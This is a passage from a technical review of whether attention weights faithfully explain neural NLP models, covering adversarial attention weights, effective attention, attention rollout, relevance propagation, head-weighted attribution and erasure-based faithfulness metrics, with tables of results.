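All four performed about as well as the original networks. But Jain and Wallace's searches had found larger differences in attention with smaller changes in output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the effect those searches suggest "a considerable exaggeration". In one positive review praising "brilliant and moving performances", a search like Jain and Wallace's moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

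Raising λ further affects the datasets differently. On diabetes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.693, the maximum, had an F1 of 0.643, which is worse than using equal weights. On IMDB, an adversary with a divergence of 0.691 still reached 0.888, slightly better than equal weights and not far below the original network's 0.902. A film-review classifier can therefore attend to almost completely different words with very little loss in F1, and this network did so across a whole test set rather than for one review at a time.

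In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simpler model, much like Jain and Wallace's networks with the average encoder, in which no information passes between words. Instead of letting it learn its own weights, they could impose weights from another network for each text. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
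|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights were better than those the simpler model learned on its own, while the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. On SST and IMDB, they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training captures something meaningful about how words relate to labels, and that an adversary can't easily imitate it.

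Anemia is the exception, with 0.932 for the adversary and 0.931 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that most patients in this dataset belong to the positive class and that a few words tend to indicate it. The adversary's weights were also closer to the original weights on this dataset, with a divergence of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the others.

These scores are good evidence that the original weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they faithfully explain the BiLSTM. The test measures how well the weighted words predict the label in a different model, and a word can help predict the label without being the one that the BiLSTM relied on. The BiLSTM also processes the whole text before assigning weights. If it has already classified a review as negative, it could put more weight on the negative words, and the weights would then pass some information about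 its prediction to the simpler model. Finally, training pushed the adversary's weights away from the original ones. If the original weights favour useful words, the adversary's are likely to favour less useful ones, whatever its own predictions depend on.

### What a trained adversary can prove

Training a new network answers the complaint about detached weights, but the new network may reach the same predictions in a different way. For instance, its encoder can learn to carry the information from *waste* to the position of another word, and the network can attend to that position instead. The original heat map and the adversary's might then each be faithful to the network that produced it.

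Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, provide some evidence that this happens. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each dataset, they grouped together the vectors with the highest attention weight in each text, then those with the second highest, and so on. They estimated the mutual information between each group and the network's outputs, then compared the groups' ranking by mutual information with their ranking by attention weight, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more importance to the top ranks.

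In BiLSTM networks with Bahdanau attention, this tau averaged 0.92. Wen and colleagues then trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method on seven classification datasets. Tau fell by only 0.02 to 0.09, even though the adversaries' weights diverged from the originals, by 0.664 on AG News, for example. The adversaries attended to different words, but the vectors they attended to most were still generally the most informative ones. The simplest explanation is that much of the information had moved with the attention.

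These results are for whole datasets and internal vectors. They don't show that the weights for any particular text are right, or which words supplied the information. Wen and colleagues say a full explanation would also have to connect the output to the original input.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement between the two 2019 papers to different assumptions about reasoning. Jain and Wallace assume that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning must be similar, so an explanation shouldn't change while the input and the decision stay the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If that is true, two networks that make the same predictions but have different heat maps are evidence against using attention as an explanation.

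The second assumption is doubtful because different methods can give the same correct answer, as when two people add up the same bill in different ways. This makes the exclusivity test hard to interpret. Changing the weights inside one network produces a combination that the network would never compute, while training another network may change the reasoning that the heat map was supposed to explain. Neither kind of adversary alone can prove that the original map was unfaithful, but both show that a correct prediction and a sensible-looking map are not enough to establish that it was faithful.

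Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded much to Jain and Wallace. They found the correlation experiments convincing. They accepted that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement for someone who wants to understand how a model as a whole gets from input to output, though not for someone who only wants a plausible explanation. They also confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, which they said should worry researchers who expect attention to provide the one true account of a model. In their 2020 summary, they wrote only that such weights are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and warned against any general verdict on attention.

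By 2023, the two sides agreed on most of this. Jain and Wiegreffe said that both search methods had found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that the value of attention as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model.

### Whether the argument applies to sentence pairs

Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests all involve assigning one of two labels to a single text, and they left NLI to future work. Wen and colleagues tried to train the same kind of adversary for SNLI and question answering, but the method didn't produce different attention weights for either. This may mean that attention in NLI is harder to manipulate, but the evidence is weak because such weights could exist without the method finding them, and Wen and colleagues give no figures for the attempt.

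Their information measure is also inconclusive for SNLI. When they trained the rest of the network with attention scores fixed in advance, tau fell by between 0.16 and 1.70 on the other datasets but by only 0.07 on SNLI. So the agreement between attention and information on SNLI hardly depended on the network learning where to attend.

Vashishth and colleagues argue that single texts were the wrong place to test attention. In a classifier that reads one text, they say, attention works as a gate, a component that lets more or less of each word's vector through. They regard the weights as real attention only when they also depend on something else, such as a second sentence. To test this, they compared networks with learned attention, equal weights and shuffled weights. The table gives the accuracy with learned attention, followed by the change in percentage points:

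| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Weights shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (NLI with more varied texts) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN question answering | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |

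Translation showed a similar pattern. In BERT, where the weights for each word depend on other words even within a single text, shuffling the weights substantially hurt performance on both kinds of task.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. They used film reviews and bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks, but not NLI. With the original weights, people usually found these words relevant on both datasets. Accuracy on the sampled reviews was 84% for those with shuffled weights and 91% for those with the original weights. On bAbI, the figures were 24% and 98%. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects a model's reasoning in tasks with two texts.

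The SNLI figures have an explanation that is less favorable to attention. In the network that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise vectors, so the hypothesis can affect the label only by changing the weights. If every premise word has the same weight, the network gives the same label to every hypothesis written for that premise. SNLI has one hypothesis for each of the three labels for every premise, so such a network will be right about a third of the time.

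With equal weights in training and testing, accuracy on SNLI fell to 33.9%, and with shuffled weights it fell to 34.7%. On MultiNLI, it fell to 34.5% and 33.5%, respectively. The experiment had effectively removed the hypothesis, and no NLI model can do well without it unless the label can be predicted from the premise alone.

Networks behave differently when the hypothesis has another route to the classifier. Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM must have had such a route, because it lost only 0.3 points on SNLI when every word had the same weight. Vashishth and colleagues also tested a version of Rocktäschel and colleagues' attention, and its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 33.9%. The original design's accuracy would probably have fallen less, because its classifier also receives the hypothesis's last output vector directly.

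Mohankumar and colleagues state that shuffling the attention weights of LSTM networks does not affect the networks' predictions. They make this claim about LSTMs in general, and their 12 datasets include SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference (NLI). The claim can't be true of a network that labels SNLI pairs well if the hypothesis reaches its classifier only through the attention weights. So the importance of attention in NLI depends on the network's design, and can't be predicted just from the fact that the task uses sentence pairs.

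Even when a prediction depends on the attention weights, the words that receive the most weight may not be the evidence for it. For example, a network like that of Vashishth and colleagues could label the swimming dog and the sleeping dog a contradiction in two ways. In both, the weights must produce an average of the premise vectors that the classifier labels a contradiction. The network might put most of the weight on *swims* because it conflicts with *sleeping*. But if the network relies on *sleeping* alone, it could put the weight on any premise position whose vector leads the classifier to that label. Shuffling the weights would ruin the prediction in both cases.

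A large drop after shuffling also does not establish exclusivity, which requires that no very different set of weights gives the same answer. It shows only that many other sets give a different one. Jain and Wallace's example of the man outside the ice cream shop shows that some SNLI pairs fail this requirement, at least when one replaces the weights by hand.

For alignment grids, in which every hypothesis word has its own weights, it may also be wrong to require that only one grid give the prediction. Jiang and colleagues could remove about 95% of the cells in a model's grid and keep its label scores nearly unchanged, so the full and reduced grids support the same prediction. This doesn't weaken an explanation based on the cells they share, but two grids that gave the same label with no important cells in common would. Finding a smallest sufficient set of cells for one prediction doesn't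 rule out a second, quite different set.

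## Why a high weight need not mean high influence, and scores that correct for it

How much an attention weight affects the answer depends on the vector it multiplies and on how later layers use the weighted average. This accounts for much of the disagreement between attention and measures of importance, and suggests ways to correct the weights. Researchers have proposed many corrected scores, but a score that corrects one fault usually leaves others.

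### Vectors that resemble each other

Suppose three positions hold the numbers 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 instead of vectors. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, their weighted average is 2.00. If the first and third positions swap weights, the average is 1.93. The swap moves the darkest cell of the heat map from the first position to the third but hardly changes the output.

The same thing happens with vectors. Write m for the plain mean of the vectors in a text and dₜ for the difference between hₜ and that mean. Because the weights sum to 1,

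c = Σₜ αₜhₜ = m + Σₜ αₜdₜ

The later layers receive m, the part the vectors share, whatever the weights are. The weights affect only how much each vector's difference from m contributes, so they have little effect when the vectors are nearly the same.

Mohankumar and colleagues measured this resemblance with conicity, the average cosine between each vector in a text and the mean of the text's vectors. It is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. In LSTM networks it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. For SNLI it was 0.56, compared with 0.27 for vectors with random directions.

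Two proposed remedies change the network rather than the score. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new vector its component along the sum of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM adds conicity to the training objective as a penalty, so training balances distinct vectors against correct predictions. On SNLI, the penalty lowered conicity to 0.12 and accuracy from 78.2% to 77.0%.

On several datasets, the attention weights of the modified networks had much more effect. Shuffling them changed the output more, and erasing positions in order of attention changed the decision sooner. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews dropped from 28.6% to 3.1%. Averaged over the datasets, the correlation between attention and gradients rose by about 65% in relative terms.

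SNLI was an exception to that last improvement. With the Diversity LSTM, attention's correlation with gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51 and its correlation with integrated gradients fell from 0.38 to 0.26, although agreement measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence improved slightly. Human judges still preferred the new heat maps for 62% of the SNLI pairs. For NLI, the remedy made the maps more plausible, but the evidence that it made them more faithful is mixed.

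The weights can still matter when the vectors are similar. If a later layer gives one label above 1.95 and another below it, the small change from 2.00 to 1.93 changes the label.

A head's weights can change without changing its output, even when the vectors it averages are quite different. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* for texts that are long relative to the size of a head. Each head in BERT averages vectors of 64 numbers. In a text with more than 65 tokens (the words and word pieces that a transformer reads), some vectors must be combinations of others, so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output.

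Their corrected score, effective attention, subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect. In the toy example, *swims*, *dog* and *camera* had the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives zero, so adding any multiple of the pattern (1, 1, −1) to the weights doesn't change the average. Removing this pattern from the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 leaves 0.40, −0.03 and 0.36. These scores produce the same average as before, (0.76, 0.33), but *camera* now scores almost as high as *swims*. The scores no longer sum to 1, and one is negative, which makes them awkward to draw as a heat map.

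In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differed more as texts grew longer. Most SNLI pairs are much shorter than that, so the part of the weights that effective attention removes can't explain a misleading heat map there. It is a much bigger problem for a document of 512 tokens, where the weights for each position can move in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output.

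Two later papers qualify the proof. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the proof starts from finished weights and ignores how the network computes them. If the key vectors are small, the network can't produce many of the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights is similar. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, efficient attention, which also removes the ambiguity but keeps the weights a probability distribution.

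### Long and short vectors

A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07 to the average. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.2, nearly three times as long. A heat map of the weights would show only the 0.7 and the 0.2.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for this in transformers. A transformer head doesn't average the vectors it receives directly. It first applies a trained transformation f to each one, so its output at position i is

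yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

They therefore scored position j by the length of what it adds, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of by αᵢⱼ alone.

The difference was largest for the separator token that BERT inserts after each of its two input texts. Earlier work had found that many heads put very large weights on this token, but that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed vectors were short and tended to be shortest where its weights were highest. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

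Attention sinks are positions that receive a lot of weight but contribute very little. They arise because the softmax makes every head distribute a total weight of 1, even when nothing in the text is useful to it. The head can still add almost nothing by putting that weight on a position with a short value vector. In language models that read from left to right, the usual sink is the first token, which every later position can attend to.

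A dark cell over a separator or a full stop may therefore mean that the head was nearly inactive. Hiding the sink and rescaling the other weights makes the map more misleading. If the sink has a weight of 0.95 and *swims* has 0.04, the rescaled map gives *swims* 0.80, although the head took almost nothing from that word.

BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75. Attention weight had almost no correlation with word frequency (0.06), so a map of the raw weights doesn't show this effect.

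Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the score on a German-to-English translation model by checking whether the source word with the highest score was the one that people had aligned with the English word. For the English word the model had just read, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with vector lengths, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. For the word it was about to write, the error rates in the best layer were 47.7% and 41.4%. Anyone who matches a row of weights with the wrong output word will therefore misread the map, even if the scores are good. The test measures agreement with human alignments, so it assesses plausibility rather than faithfulness.

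A vector's length also doesn't indicate its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, or both can point in a direction that has no effect on the later layers. Length-based scores also don't correct for similar vectors. In the example with 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, the first position gets a score of 1.6 and the other two about 0.2 each, although moving the weight to another position would hardly change the output.

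### Positions that no longer stand for one word

In BERT, a word typically contributes much less to the vector at its own position than in Wiegreffe and Pinter's imagined film review, where the vector at *movie* was 80% *movie*. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to the vector at each position. The median contribution of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed more than the position's own word at about 30% of positions.

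Brunner and colleagues could still match 93% of the last layer's vectors with the right input word after learning a linear transformation. This is compatible with the earlier result because the match only required picking the word out from the others in the same text, which had 58 tokens on average. A vector can contain enough information about *movie* to identify it and still consist mostly of context. The word under a heat map's cell therefore identifies the position correctly but poorly describes what the vector there contains.

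Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the attention back through the layers to the original words. In a transformer, each position adds what it collects by attention to the vector it already had. They represent this by averaging the matrix of attention weights W with the identity matrix I, which stands for each position keeping its own content:

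A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. Each entry in the result is the sum, over all paths from an output position to an input word, of the product of the weights along the path.

Suppose a two-layer network has positions for the words *swims* and *dog*, and an extra position C that the classifier reads. In the second layer, C puts a weight of 0.9 on *swims* and 0.1 on *dog*. In the first layer, *swims* puts 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on *dog*, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. Rollout averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, so C takes 0.5 from itself, 0.45 from *swims* and 0.05 from *dog*, and the vector at *swims* is 60% *swims* and 40% *dog*. This gives *swims* a score of 0.45 × 0.6, or 0.27, and *dog* a score of 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05, or 0.23. The two words score almost the same under rollout, even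 though their weights in the last layer are 0.9 and 0.1.

Attention flow, their second method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from each word to the output. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, both words get 0.45 because the method computes the flow for each word as if no other word were using the network. Rollout tends to give sharper maps, while flow spreads the credit over a set of words.

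Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". They also tested DistilBERT on film-review sentences. The table gives rank correlations between the last layer's scores and two measures of importance. One of these, blank-out, replaces one word at a time with an unknown-word token.

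| Score | Verb task, blank-out | Verb task, gradients | Film reviews, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, the gain over the last layer's raw weights is large. But the first layer's raw weights, where the positions haven't yet mixed, already had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out. On the film reviews, none of the scores was much use. The verb task is unusual because one noun normally determines the answer. A method that finds that noun may still do badly when the evidence is spread out.

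Rollout uses only the attention weights, ignoring the size and direction of the vectors and everything the network computes between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which studies the method's mathematics, therefore treats its "influence" as a property of the rollout calculation, not as a description of how the network's vectors actually change. Rollout also ignores the label. If a network gives a pair probabilities of 0.5 for contradiction and 0.4 for neutral, rollout produces the same map for both.

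Attention rollout has further problems in language models that generate text. Each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the first tokens collect attention at every layer. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both rollout and attention flow will be biased towards these tokens unless one corrects for this. In *AtMan* (2023), an adapted form of rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 on the question-answering dataset SQuAD. The AtMan method, which alters the attention to parts of the input and records the effect on the output, reached 73.7.

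### Evidence against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a word supports the answer or counts against it. In the pair about the swimming dog, both sentences contain the word *dog*. An alignment between the two mentions probably has a high weight and, if anything, makes entailment more likely, even though the network answers "contradiction".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, illustrate the problem with a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which the network classifies as negative. To put numbers on such a case, let the score for "negative" be the weighted sum Σₜ αₜsₜ, where sₜ is the score that position t would give if it had all the weight:

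| Word | Weight αₜ | Score sₜ | Weight times score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *good* | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| *horrible* | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Other words | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.4. *Good* has the highest weight, but erasing it and rescaling the other weights raises the score to 1.8, making the review look even more negative. Someone who took the darkest word as the reason for the answer would be wrong, because that word counts against the answer.

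Gradient-weighted attention, one of the rankings that Serrano and Smith used, fixes this by multiplying each weight by its gradient. Here the gradient is sₜ, so the products are the values in the last column, which have the right signs and order. In a deeper network, the gradient describes only the effect of a small change to a weight, and the products no longer add up to the score.

For their test, Liu and colleagues took the item with the largest score in each input, ignoring its sign, and removed it. If the score was positive but the network became more confident in its answer, they counted a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing items. The table gives the percentage of violations on restaurant and business reviews, news articles and questions about photos:

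| Score | Yelp | AG News | Visual question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention times the sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention times the size of the gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention times the gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The item with the most attention counted against the answer between 28% and 40% of the time. The missing sign explains only part of this. Multiplying by the size of the gradient also reduced violations, even though the resulting scores are still never negative, probably because it puts a different item first. In the restaurant example, it gives *good* 0.5 and *horrible* 0.9, so *horrible* comes first. Some of raw attention's violations probably involved items that had little effect either way.

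Scores based on vector length did about as badly as raw attention, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. Violations also became more common for almost every method as Liu and colleagues added layers to their networks. The test checks only one item per input, so a method can pass it while ranking all the other words badly. It also favors gradient-weighted attention, which estimates the effect of a small change to the same prediction that the test measures.

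Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) tracks signs more thoroughly. It starts with the network's output score and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to what they contributed. If a unit computed 2 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 4, its inputs receive 6 and −2, which add up to 4. Unlike rollout, LRP accounts for the whole computation.

Attention makes this division harder because it multiplies weights and vectors that the network has computed. One version, AttnLRP, gives half the credit to each and passes the weights' share back through the softmax. Another, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the vectors.

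*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting credit equally between the two factors in a multiplication can give arbitrary results. Consider 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the 4 gets half the credit, or 12, and the 2 and the 3 get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The order of multiplication changes the explanation but not the output. Leave-one-out importance is 24 for all three numbers in either case, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

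They then compared the methods with leave-one-out importance in BERT, using single sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). The table shows the average correlations:

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. think the softmax rule fails there because it relies on small changes. If several positions have equally high attention scores, removing one may have a large effect even though changing it slightly has little.

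CP-LRP's advantage depends on the test. On SST, deleting words cumulatively, most relevant first, lowered the network's score more with AttnLRP's ranking than with CP-LRP's. Even the best correlation with leave-one-out importance on full reviews is only 0.26, although leave-one-out importance is itself a weak guide when a long review repeats its evidence.

Because CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, it also leaves out any effect a word has on the answer by directing attention to other words. This matters for NLI. In the SNLI network that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the hypothesis can affect the label only through the attention weights, so CP-LRP would give every word of the hypothesis a relevance of zero.

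### Choosing which heads to count

Today's language models have hundreds or thousands of attention heads, many of which are irrelevant to any particular answer. Suppose one head gives a piece of evidence a weight of 0.6 and a comma 0.1, while another gives the evidence 0.1 and the comma 0.8 because the comma serves as an attention sink. Averaging the two heads gives the evidence 0.35 and the comma 0.45. Adding the first head's weights to a tenth of the second's gives the evidence 0.61 and the comma 0.18.

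The coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted to the effects of random deletions work in this way. Their method, AT2, scores a passage s as

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the passage, averaged over the words of the response, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. To fit the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and made 32 altered versions of each, blocking attention to every token with a probability of one half. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new response afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

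In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini had to find the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Other heads attended to unrelated text, and the average attention over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 gave its highest scores to tokens related to the answer, much as a method that altered the same text 256 times did.

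Beyond the example, AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients on two measures for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a model that writes out its reasoning. The first measure is how far the probability of the response falls after removing the five highest-scoring passages. The second is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those from the task itself. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to discard the less important passages in HotpotQA, where most passages are distractors, the model answered more questions correctly.

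AT2 corrects for several faults without identifying them. If a head's weights have little effect, for example because it mostly attends to sinks, its coefficient will be near zero. But each head has the same coefficient for every text. If a head matters only in sentences with negation, its coefficient will be too low for those sentences and too high for the rest. AT2 also predicts the effect of removing a passage, not how the model used it, so a high score for *sleeping* doesn't show whether the model compared it with *swims*.

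*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images. It uses the attention from every head in every layer (1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer) to predict what would happen if the model couldn't attend to a region of the image. The training examples include only cases where the model's final answer was correct, so the scores may be less reliable for wrong answers, which most need explaining.

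### Influence through generated steps

Many current models write intermediate steps before answering, so the evidence may reach the answer through text the model has written. Suppose a model receives the pair about the dog and writes "A swimming dog is awake" before it answers "contradiction". If the answer depends mostly on that intermediate sentence, a score for the premise's direct influence could be close to zero even though the premise determined the answer.

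Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. They use an existing importance measure to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether it comes from the prompt or from the model. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1 for each generated sentence. The results form a graph, and the influence of a prompt sentence on the answer is the sum over all paths between them. If A is the matrix of rescaled scores, this is

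Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

It is much the same calculation as attention rollout, but across sentences instead of layers.

In the dog example, suppose the intermediate sentence depends 0.9 on the premise and 0.1 on the hypothesis, and the answer depends 0.8 on the intermediate sentence and 0.2 directly on the hypothesis. Counting only direct influence gives the premise 0 and the hypothesis 0.2. Including indirect influence through the graph gives the premise 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the hypothesis 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

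Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five importance measures on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. In one test, they deleted prompt sentences in order of score and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than direct influence in all 80 comparisons in their main results, by an average of 16% on mathematics problems and 11% on two other datasets.

In the other test, they added irrelevant sentences to the mathematics problems and measured coverage, the share of the relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%, but the improvement varied widely between measures. For a measure that replaces sentences and records the effect, coverage on the smaller Qwen model rose from 0.19 to 0.44. For attention multiplied by integrated gradients, the only measure in the comparison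 that used attention, it rose from 0.35 to 0.38 on the same model and fell slightly on the larger one. Coverage also assumes that the model used every relevant sentence equally, so it is closer to a test of plausibility, and the deletion results are better evidence of faithfulness.

Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because negative values become unstable when multiplied along many paths, and keeping them made the explanations less faithful in their tests. This loses the sign again, so the graph can show that an intermediate sentence mattered, but not that the model gave its answer in spite of that sentence.

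### Why a head attends where it does

Rollout, vector lengths and CP-LRP all take the attention weights as given. So did earlier attribution graphs from the AI company Anthropic, which trace how features inside a language model affect each other and the output. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that researchers extract with an auxiliary model and can often describe in words. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, explains the attention patterns themselves through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

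If the query and key vectors are each a sum of features, the attention score is a sum of products, one for every pair of features. Imagine that the query at *sleeping* combines a feature for activities with one for being asleep, and the key at *swims* combines the feature for activities with one for being in water. Leaving out the scaling, two heads could then reach the same score of 2.4 in different ways:

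| Query feature and key feature | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and activity | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Activity and water | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Asleep and activity | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Asleep and water | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If the two heads' scores also match at the other positions, their heat maps are identical. The first head attends to *swims* because both words name activities, and it would do the same if the hypothesis described the dog as paddling. The second responds to the combination of being asleep and being in water, which is much closer to the reason for the contradiction.

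A decomposition like this explains why a head attends to a word but not what information from that word contributes to the answer, so Kamath and colleagues need the rest of the graph to connect the attention to the output. The products also explain only the score before the softmax, so explaining the weight on *swims* requires comparing its products with those at the other positions.

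## Testing attention in language models by removing or replacing words

The most direct way to check whether a language model's answer depended on the words it attended to is to remove words from the input. The benchmark *ERASER* provides two scores for this, which many later tests have adapted. Let r be the words that an explanation selects from the input x, and let m be the probability the model gives to the label it originally chose:

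comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model needs the selected words, and low sufficiency, meaning those words are nearly enough by themselves. Suppose a model gives the pair about the swimming dog a probability of 0.75 for contradiction, and an explanation selects *swims* and *sleeping*. If the probability falls to 0.35 without these words, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If it is 0.70 with only these words, sufficiency is 0.05. A model that relied on *sleeping* alone could also produce these good scores, because including a word that has no effect on the model doesn't worsen either score.

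Attention ranks words without selecting a set, so *ERASER* uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averages the results. For a classifier that combined BERT with an LSTM and an attention layer, the scores on e-SNLI were:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
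| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Removing the most attended words hurt the prediction only slightly more than removing random ones, and keeping only the most attended words preserved the prediction less well than keeping random ones. But the model's confidence fell by 0.389 even when it saw only the words LIME selected, and it isn't clear how much of that drop came from missing evidence.

### When removing words damages the text

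If someone keeps only *swims* and *sleeping*, the premise becomes "swims" and the hypothesis becomes "sleeping". Ordinary NLI datasets contain no pairs like this, so the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence may drop because evidence is missing or because the model handles broken text erratically.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on accidents of training, whereas people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. They don't think ambiguity about the cause of the change is the real problem. For a single trained model, they say, removing the words clearly caused it, and a model that handled broken text well would be a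 different model.

They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token, which never appeared in that training. Suppose the model gives *awful* a probability of 0.95 for "negative". If it happens to give the mask token 0.90, *awful* has an importance of 0.05. A model from another training run might give the mask token 0.30, which would make the importance 0.65, even if both models had learned the same thing about *awful*.

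The method of removal also affects accuracy, even when the missing words are identical. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from SNLI pairs in five ways: deleting them, replacing them with the mask token, setting their vectors to zero, blocking attention to them, and averaging over likely substitutes. Blocking attention and using the mask token reduced accuracy least. The better of these two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 percentage points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa.

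Their remedy was to make broken text familiar. For every training example, they added a copy with 50% to 95% of its words removed and kept the original label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The explanation scores for SNLI, multiplied here by 100, also changed:

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, retrained model | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, retrained model |
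|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
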